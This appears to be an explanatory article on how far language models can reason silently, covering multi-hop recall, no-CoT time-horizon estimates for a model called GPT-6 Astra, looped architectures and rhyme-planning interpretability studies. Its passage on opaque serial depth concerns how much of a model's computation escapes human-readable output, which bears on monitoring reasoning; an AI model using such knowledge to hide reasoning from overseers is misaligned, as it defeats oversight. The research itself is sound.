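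| Facts far away, long text | Facts beside the decision, long text | Facts and decision alone | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Finding the facts |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The length of the text, or interference from it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Combining the facts |

Moving a sentence also hints that it matters. The experimenter can control for this by moving several irrelevant sentences with it, such as ones about the crew and the weather.

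The version with only the facts is necessary because length alone can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. With about 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. They then put the information right next to the question, with 30,000 blank spaces before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral 7B, depending on the task.

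Du and colleagues even blocked attention to the filler, so that the only remaining difference was the gap in position between the information and the question. Llama's score on school mathematics problems still dropped from 86.1% to 66.5%. They link such losses to a bias towards certain positions that models pick up in training. If they are right, the cause isn't a lack of computing steps, because the short version of the problem needs just as many. The commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o's score on the mathematics problems fell by 7 points, while Gemini 2.0's rose.

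Modarressi and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary text. Even when the relevant fact was within the last 2,000 tokens of the prompt, accuracy on the harder questions fell as prompts got longer.

A model can also bring the facts closer to its answer by copying them out first, as in notes or an outline. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone. When the mathematics problems were padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method added 5.6 points even without padding, so shortening the text accounts for most of the gain but perhaps not all of it. Pointing to the facts may be enough for some models. Banerjee and colleagues showed models an answer format that lists the supporting line numbers before the answer. Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points on texts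 of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, while GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing.

### A convention in another file

Programmers meet the same problem in large repositories. Suppose a shop's code stores all prices in whole pence, as documented in its contributor guide, and someone asks a model to write a function that takes £5 off an order. The usual line is `price - 5`, but the right one here is `price - 500`. The wrong line runs without an error and takes off only five pence.

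If the agent never opened the guide, the convention was missing from its context. If it opened the guide 50,000 tokens earlier, an experimenter can copy the sentence about pence to just above the function and run the model again. If the model then wrote `price - 500`, that would show it could apply the convention but had overlooked it the first time.

Du and colleagues measured something close to this with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They put each function's description first, then 30,000 blank spaces, then the instruction to write the code. Llama's score fell by 19.4 points and GPT-4o's by 3.1. The distant text in these problems describes the function the model has to write. A general rule about pence doesn't mention the discount function, so it should be harder for attention to find.

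## How many steps a model can take before it writes anything

The depth view and the training view disagree about how many dependent steps a model can complete before it writes its first word. Researchers usually measure this with questions of two or more hops that the model must answer immediately. The number of hops that models can complete has risen quickly since 2024, and it depends heavily on what kind of fact links the hops. A shortage of layers would be the natural explanation if every model failed beyond about the same number of hops, however its developers had trained it.

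### Two facts from memory

In 2022, Press and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often failed even when they could answer both halves separately, which Press and colleagues called the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets both single steps right and the combined question wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because it includes only examples where the model knows both facts. Venuto and Venuto review earlier research which found that increasing model size alone had not closed the gap.

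Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for two-hop reasoning inside three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop is from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second is from Wonder to his mother. To test the first hop, they swapped in a different song and compared how strongly the model's internal vector at the end of the title pointed to Wonder's name. The link to the name was stronger with the right song in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

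To test the second hop, they artificially strengthened the name and checked whether the model's answer moved towards its answer to a direct question about Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, as before. For some types of question, both hops worked together more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The largest of the three has 80 layers and the smallest has 32, so extra layers did not by themselves help the models use the bridge fact.

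In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) identified the layers where each hop happens. They took the internal vector at a chosen word and layer and inserted it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. For example, if a vector from the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" makes the model write "John Lennon", it already contains the bridge fact. They could read the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. The bridge usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the prompt.

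In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 9 when the model got the question right and around layer 12 when it got it wrong. If the second hop starts late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact it needs. Two of the six models don't fit this account, because the bridge appeared slightly earlier on the questions they got wrong.

Biran and colleagues copied late vectors back into earlier layers, and at least one choice of layers produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions. This is an upper limit, because they counted a question as repaired if any choice worked, and nobody would know in advance which one would. Still, many of these models stored both facts and lacked only a usable layer in which to look up the second.

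### Right answers without any reasoning

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model took two steps. Suppose a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because Johansson and the United States often appear in the same texts, or because "United States" is a common answer to prompts that ask for a country. In that case the model has made an average choice that happens to be right, but the test counts it as reasoning.

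Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered using such shortcuts. For their own test, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. They also dropped questions that a model might get right without seeing the subject. That left 7,232 questions, which they gave to 41 models.

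The results cover only questions for which a model knew both facts. When the bridge was a country, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time. When the bridge was a year, as in the Olympics example, they did so only about 5% of the time. With written reasoning, the models did much better and the type of bridge mattered far less.

Both kinds of question have two hops, and a model has the same layers for each, so the number of steps can't explain a gap between 80% and 5%. There were only 166 questions about countries and 6,975 about years, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions within each group. The gap fits better with the training view, which holds that models have had more practice using some facts as bridges than others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later work, where models often retrieve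 the bridge correctly but their higher layers then don't use it.

### Three hops, and the effect of filler

By January 2026, the best models had gone well beyond this. A new set of test questions linked well-known facts through numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall the age, then the element. Three-hop questions add another link, as in a question about the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is someone's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

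| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models didn't always score higher than older ones, as Claude Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. To work around this, the researchers wrote the start of Gemini's answer themselves and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

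Part of Gemini's score came from *filler tokens*, extra tokens with no useful content. In this test, the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The same filler raised Claude Opus 4's score on two hops from 17% to 31%, and repeating the question several times helped about as much.

Filler adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. But it gives the model 300 more positions at which to look up several possibilities at once, and the last position can use the results. So the questions that a model gets right only with filler don't require more dependent steps than its layers allow. The simplest form of the depth view wrongly predicts that filler won't help these models.

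Recalling a fact from memory also seems harder for a model than finding it in the prompt. When the prompt included a table of all the possible facts for each hop, and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop ones correctly. The questions had as many hops as before, but the model only had to match text.

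These results settled a January 2023 forecast by the researcher Leo Gao, who suggested that models would still struggle to combine facts silently by 2026. Gao's easier test question was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got that right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

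### Silent reasoning in human minutes

Hops are a poor measure for problems that don't divide neatly into facts, such as a chess puzzle. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) instead measured problems by how long people need to solve them. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. The prompts and output settings stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

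For each question, the researchers estimated how long a typical person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with human times, and for others the researchers ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times from examples. They then fitted a curve for each model, which in its simplest form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a question that takes people time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's *time horizon*.

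GPT-5.5's silent time horizon was about three minutes. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled every 373 days, though the data are consistent with anything from 167 to 691 days. At that rate it would reach about seven minutes in 2028 and 25 minutes in 2030. Other researchers had found that the time horizon for programming tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues say the difference arose because most of the progress after GPT-4 came from what models write before they answer.

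As a check, the researchers replaced human time with the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needs to solve a question. They gave o3-mini eight attempts at each question and used the shortest successful one. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and this horizon doubled every 437 days. The two measures use different data, so their agreement makes the steady growth more believable.

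A minute of human time doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps. A person may spend three minutes on twenty independent multiplications, which a model can do in parallel, or on a short chain in which each step depends on the one before. Some of the benchmarks also test recall, where a person needs time to work out something the model has memorized. The horizon therefore measures how much human effort a model can replace without writing, but not how many steps it can take in sequence.

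### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Four days later, the team behind the time horizons ran 37 of its benchmarks on the model, with about 29,000 questions in all. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the results, and a selection of them shows how uneven the improvement was.

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
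|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of links) | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Test-case prediction (programming) | 54% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| A-level questions, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
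| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number grid with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. It may have taken fewer than ten steps in a row, because a model that doubles the length of its jumps each round can cover ten links in four rounds. This kind of shortcut may be harder to use on Sudoku and KenKen, because a solver often has to try a number, find that it leads to a contradiction and go back. Astra fails some puzzles that an average person can solve in a few minutes.

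Astra did so well elsewhere that the team could no longer measure its time horizon properly. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when a model has mastered it. A saturated benchmark shows that the model's limit is above it, but not how far above.

On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best-fitting curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, and b was only 0.276. This curve is so flat that doubling the length of a question lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 45%. Raising it from 50% to 80% would take a question about 150 times shorter, or one minute long. When success depends so little on length, small changes in the data move the 50% point a lot, and its uncertainty range ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

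The team therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. Including them made the curve steeper (b rose to 0.554) and lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

How far the estimate falls depends on the invented data. With three hypothetical benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the middle estimate was 43 minutes. When the team instead removed the saturated benchmarks and added no hypothetical ones, the horizon came to about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it ignores the tasks Astra does best. A reader of the results objected that the curve fitted to real data does not predict the zeros the team assumed. The reply was that a curve fitted to saturated tasks isn't informative either, and that success on tasks lasting days would be surprising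 in a model that still fails at KenKen.

The team's best guess for the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute arrived at a similar figure, 30 minutes, from mathematics alone. On the earlier trend, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years, and going from 3 to 40 would have taken almost four. But GPT-5.5's horizon was uncertain, with a range from under one minute to 62 minutes, which overlaps the team's estimate. Scores on individual benchmarks are stronger evidence of a jump than the horizon.

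The comparison isn't perfectly even. Astra received a new instruction to answer from immediate recall, which may have suited it better than the earlier prompts suited GPT-5.5. Astra also answered each question only once, while GPT-5.5's score is an average of eight tries. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between 1% and 55% on ARC-AGI-2. The software also reported that Astra used no reasoning tokens.

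Filler still helped Astra on some tasks. With 500 counting tokens after the question, its score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, to almost 90%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gained about 4 points. Doubling the filler to 1,000 tokens brought no clear further gain in mathematics. So even in September 2026, the number of layers was not the only limit on silent answers.

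### One chain, lengthened a hop at a time

Rohan Subramani, who had first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, wrote 24 new questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. Four of the questions form a series in which each has one more hop than the last. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The longer ones have the same answer but describe Belgrade less directly.

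| Where the chain starts | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, through the birth city of Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last three hops are identical in all four questions, and Astra never failed when it started from Belgrade. Its mistakes on the longer versions must therefore come from the added hops or from the longer chain. With 50 attempts at each question, the drop from 70% to 62% could be chance, but the drop to 20% is too large for that. This result looks much more like a limit on successive steps than the benchmark averages do.

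Subramani estimates Astra's limit at about four to five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. Astra's time horizon is probably above 15 minutes, but people who knew all the facts could answer the questions it gets wrong in less than two minutes, so long chains of recalled facts are evidently a weak point. Neither model ever decoded a message in an unfamiliar cipher from one worked example.

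Because Subramani made up the questions, Astra can't have seen them in training, although it may have seen some of the links. The set is small, and Subramani didn't sample its topics systematically. It is useful because it lengthens a single chain in a controlled way, which the larger benchmarks don't do.

A test of chained arithmetic, which requires no outside facts, gives similar results. The model reads a list of assignments, such as "b = b - d" followed by "d = a + 1", and must immediately state the final value of one variable. According to *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, the chain length at which accuracy fell to 50% was about four times as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as high as for GPT-4.

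Some of that was guesswork, because on long lists with a single variable Astra could sometimes predict the result from statistical regularities without doing every step. Two further versions removed the most obvious of these shortcuts. One used only swaps, like the cup game, and the other used addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, so that any final value remained possible. All models scored lower, but Astra's chains were still about three times as long as those of the other OpenAI models.

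Comparisons with other companies' models are scarce. Anthropic's systems blocked the arithmetic test on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because it looked like an attempt to copy the model. None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which came later, so the figures are current only to September 2026.

### Running the same layers more than once

One way to give a model more steps is to reuse its layers. A *looped transformer* passes its internal vectors through the same layers two or more times before it produces a token, which is also called recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. The model runs its 22 layers twice, feeding the output of layer 22 back into layer 1, so it gets 44 layer applications from the weights of 22 layers.

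The second run takes about as much computation as 22 additional layers would, but it uses less memory because the model stores fewer weights. Nanbeige's developers tried more than two runs, but the gains were too small to justify slower and less stable training.

Other looped models differ in what they repeat and how often. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. The Universal Transformer of 2018 repeats a single layer and can stop earlier for some tokens than for others. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers, for a total of 132 layer applications with 32 loops and 260 with 64.

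Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores in school mathematics and programming continued to improve. Raschka also describes experiments that kept the number of weights fixed, in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at mathematics problems with several steps. Both results agree with the depth view, since the additional steps helped most on tasks that need them.

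Looping may help with recalled facts for another reason. If the model finds the bridge late in the first run, its early layers can use it when they run again, much as they could when Biran and colleagues manually copied vectors from late layers back into early ones.

Some designs go further and carry internal vectors from one token to the next. Meta's COCONUT can use its final internal vector as the next input in place of a word, so it can take many steps without writing anything. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, combines that vector with the token it has just chosen. A vector of thousands of numbers can hold far more information than a single token, which carries about 17 bits.

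To compare such designs, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, turned this into a precise count of operations. For a standard transformer the count is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of the internal vectors, n is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Making the text eight times longer raises this to only 5,340. Running all the layers twice doubles it to 10,320, and a thousand steps of the COCONUT kind would bring it to more than five million.

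Written reasoning doesn't add to this depth, because each word is readable and so ends the chain. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000. Depth is an upper limit on how many steps a model can take in a row without writing anything. It doesn't measure how many of those steps a model has learned to use, and the difference between country and year questions shows how much that number can vary within one model.

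### Whether looping explains the jump

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, adds that the technique applies to only part of the model. He also reports that OpenAI researchers who criticised the reporting said the company had limited its use of the technique. Raschka considers looping in Astra very likely but still unconfirmed, even though the researchers' remark sounds like an admission.

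In the clearest public statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That could describe either a model that loops through its layers twice or an ordinary model with more layers. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra doesn't mention looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that a looped model starts with fewer layers than GPT-4.

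Subramani came to think that looping accounts for much of the improvement, even with a total depth at most double GPT-4's. A looped model gets several chances to recall facts stored in its early layers, and what it carries from one run to the next isn't limited to a single token. Subramani reports that OpenAI instead attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, and objects that intelligence isn't a mechanism and that something specific must let Astra recall and combine more facts in a row.

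Raschka thinks the improvement came mostly from better training data and methods. Training can supply the kind of mechanism Subramani asks for. For example, Huang and colleagues used a curriculum that taught a 28-layer network to look 256 steps ahead in a proof without changing its architecture. OpenAI may have achieved something similar on a larger scale without adding layers.

A modest increase in depth might also lengthen a model's silent horizon more than expected. In the time-horizon team's experiments with open models, a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that held in general, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, from 3 minutes to 19, close to the estimate for Astra. But the researchers had little confidence in the exact figure, because their models differed in other ways too. Repeated layers probably add less than new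 ones, and OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-5.5.

The chained arithmetic is harder to explain by depth alone. If a model needs a fixed number of layers for each assignment, doubling its depth should let it handle at most twice as many assignments, but Astra handled about seven times as many as GPT-4. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* suggests that a looped model could get past this limit through the memory where attention stores its keys and values. In an ordinary transformer, layer 1 at a new token can't read what higher layers computed at earlier tokens, but some looped models save memory by sharing this storage across several loops.

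Suppose each token gets ten loops but the memory has room for only five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. When the next token arrives, its first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop and can continue from there. The chain of silent steps could grow with every token in the text, including filler, although no token gets more than ten loops. Huginn's developers described such a scheme, but nothing published shows that Astra uses one. Pachocki's statement doesn't rule it out either, because Pachocki didn't specify whether the depth refers to one token or to the whole text.

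More loops, better training and shared memory would each lengthen the chains Astra can follow, so its scores alone can't show which is responsible. A cleaner experiment would change only the number of loops in one trained model and test it each time on the same set of new multi-hop questions and simple recall questions. If looping is responsible, fewer loops should sharply reduce accuracy on the long chains but leave simple recall about the same. Outsiders can run this experiment on open looped models, but only OpenAI can run it on Astra.

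## Whether models plan ahead without writing a plan

A model plans when it chooses a word because of one that comes later. Answering a question with several steps doesn't require this, because the model only has to reach the answer. In the harbour story, the writer leaves a lamp dark because a ship will later turn away. A model could do the same if its internal activity already represented the ending when it described the lamp. Otherwise it can only write the set-up that is typical for the text so far.

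The smallest case of planning ahead is choosing between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the noun will be "accountant". If the model doesn't represent that noun yet, its best guess is "a", which is more common.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define *latent planning* by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to write that word or idea at some point after the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or idea.

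A model could represent a later word without using it to choose the words that come first. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin does not affect that word.

Many studies of planning rely on *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can predict a word ten tokens early, the vectors contain information about that word. However, a probe could also predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting doesn't require a plan. Probes can pick up information that the model never uses, too. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the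 output changes, which is called a *causal intervention*.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another that introduced an animal. A probe could predict well above chance which of four common animals the model would choose, using the vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its sentence.

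Hanna and Ameisen repeated this and then replaced the vectors at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model named the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually named the same animal as before. The vectors that the probe read therefore had little effect on the choice, although the replacement covered only one token, and a plan could still have influenced the answer through earlier words in the prompt. The wording before the animal was also not very specific to it, since "small, curious" fits many other creatures as well as it fits a fox.

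### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

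To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model in a more readable form. This network breaks the model's activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. Before the model had written any of the second line, these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which is a token with its own internal vectors.

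Because the tracing uses an imitation of the model, the researchers tested its results by changing the activity of Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The middle of the line also depended on the planned word. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that suited "habit" instead. This example therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

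In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. Some lines led up to the word better than others. "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow leads naturally to "green". But a rhyme about a bot called Claude became "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line suggests the color.

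Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the features. They say that their method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The experiment therefore shows that Haiku can plan a line, but it does not measure how often Haiku does so.

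A newer method gives similar signs of planning in a much newer model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal vectors into ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these sentences show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it writes the word. Without an intervention, such a reading is only the same kind of evidence as a successful probe.

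### Preparing for later words or helping them by accident

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two reasons why a model may contain information that helps with a later word. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that is useless there but will help at a later one. In *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

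Normal training encourages both. An error at token 50 adjusts the computation at that position and also at the earlier positions it drew on. Wu and colleagues compared this with *myopic training*, in which an error at token 50 doesn't adjust the computation at earlier positions. If a myopic model predicts text almost as well as a normal one, the normal model gains little from pre-caching.

They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and at position n it must output

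yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ,

where zₙ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. So the model usually repeats the current number when p is small, but sometimes it has to add up the sines of the previous ten. The sine for position n is never needed at position n itself. A two-layer model can still save effort by computing each sine as the number arrives, because otherwise it has to compute ten at once.

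With p set to 0.01, a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained model computed the sines in advance anyway. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B.

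Pre-caching differs from latent planning. The stored sines help the model produce later outputs but don't shape the ones in between, so they involve no backward planning. A representation of "accountant" helps the model write "an" as the very next token, so even myopic training could teach the model to form it. The "rabbit" features at Haiku's line break look more like pre-caching, because the next words, "His hunger", would also suit a line ending in "habit".

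### From one article to a whole line

Hanna and Ameisen tested how planning changes with size in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their test of "a" versus "an" used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", the average choice, which was right 77% of the time. The 14-billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

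A second test showed that small models can choose the wrong earlier word even when they can work out the later one. The models read about a group of animals, some of which had left, and had to finish a sentence about how many remained. Small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. When the researchers supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number.

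The models contained features for the planned words, and these affected whether the models chose "a" or "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made successful models worse at choosing "an". Making such features five times stronger greatly improved the models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help. Cases that called for "a" barely changed, probably because the models already choose "a" by default.

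The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would involve no planning. This is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the choice of verb also depended on features for the number. However, the models did not plan in every similar task. In Spanish, they had few features for the planned nouns, and no model chose the less common article "la" correctly more than 60% of the time.

Couplets require a longer plan. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning when it began most second lines. Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line end led it to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

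To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines the model had written with the new rhyme, then checked whether these lines made the new rhyme easier to produce than the original lines did. The new lines didn't, so the model met the first condition but largely failed the second.

A few couplets were different. For example, the 14-billion model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while the models wrote ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes adapted a whole phrase to fit, such as "had a recurring dream". Both results show planning, but only over a few words.

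### Where the rhyme information sits

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for plans at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. But in ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

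They then ran each model on pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the model's internal vectors from one first line into the other, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the line the vectors came from.

| Model | Vectors replaced at the last word | Vectors replaced at the line break |
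|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In that model, control passes from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within a layer, carry most of the information across. The other models had similar information at the line break but took it from the rhyme word instead. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each, but the gap between 67% and 2% is far too large to be chance.

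By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What's the Plan?* that all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, plan ahead. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for first lines with one rhyme and its vectors for first lines with the other. They then added this difference to the model's vector at a single token while it wrote.

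Adding the vector for another rhyme at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The vector could also change the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote that a house stood for years "enduring every trick". With the vector added, it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain".

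To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance. So the rest of the second line had made the rhyme somewhat more likely, even in models with a billion parameters.

### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies disagree more about what counts as a plan than about the facts. Replacing the vectors for "fright" with those for "fear" is close to replacing the word itself. A model that uses that word only at the end of the line will still switch to the new rhyme, without having planned anything at the start. Producing the new rhyme therefore doesn't show when the model selected it.

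Success at the line break is more informative because the model must already have moved the information there. But Ma and Rui counted changes in the rhyming sound, not in the specific word, so Gemma-3-27B may store only a sound at the line break. Haiku's features represented specific words.

The tests also differ in what they count as backward planning. Maar and colleagues count any preparation above chance, which could come entirely from the last two or three words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information, and they usually affect the next word only towards the end of the line. This resembles the short phrases Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen.

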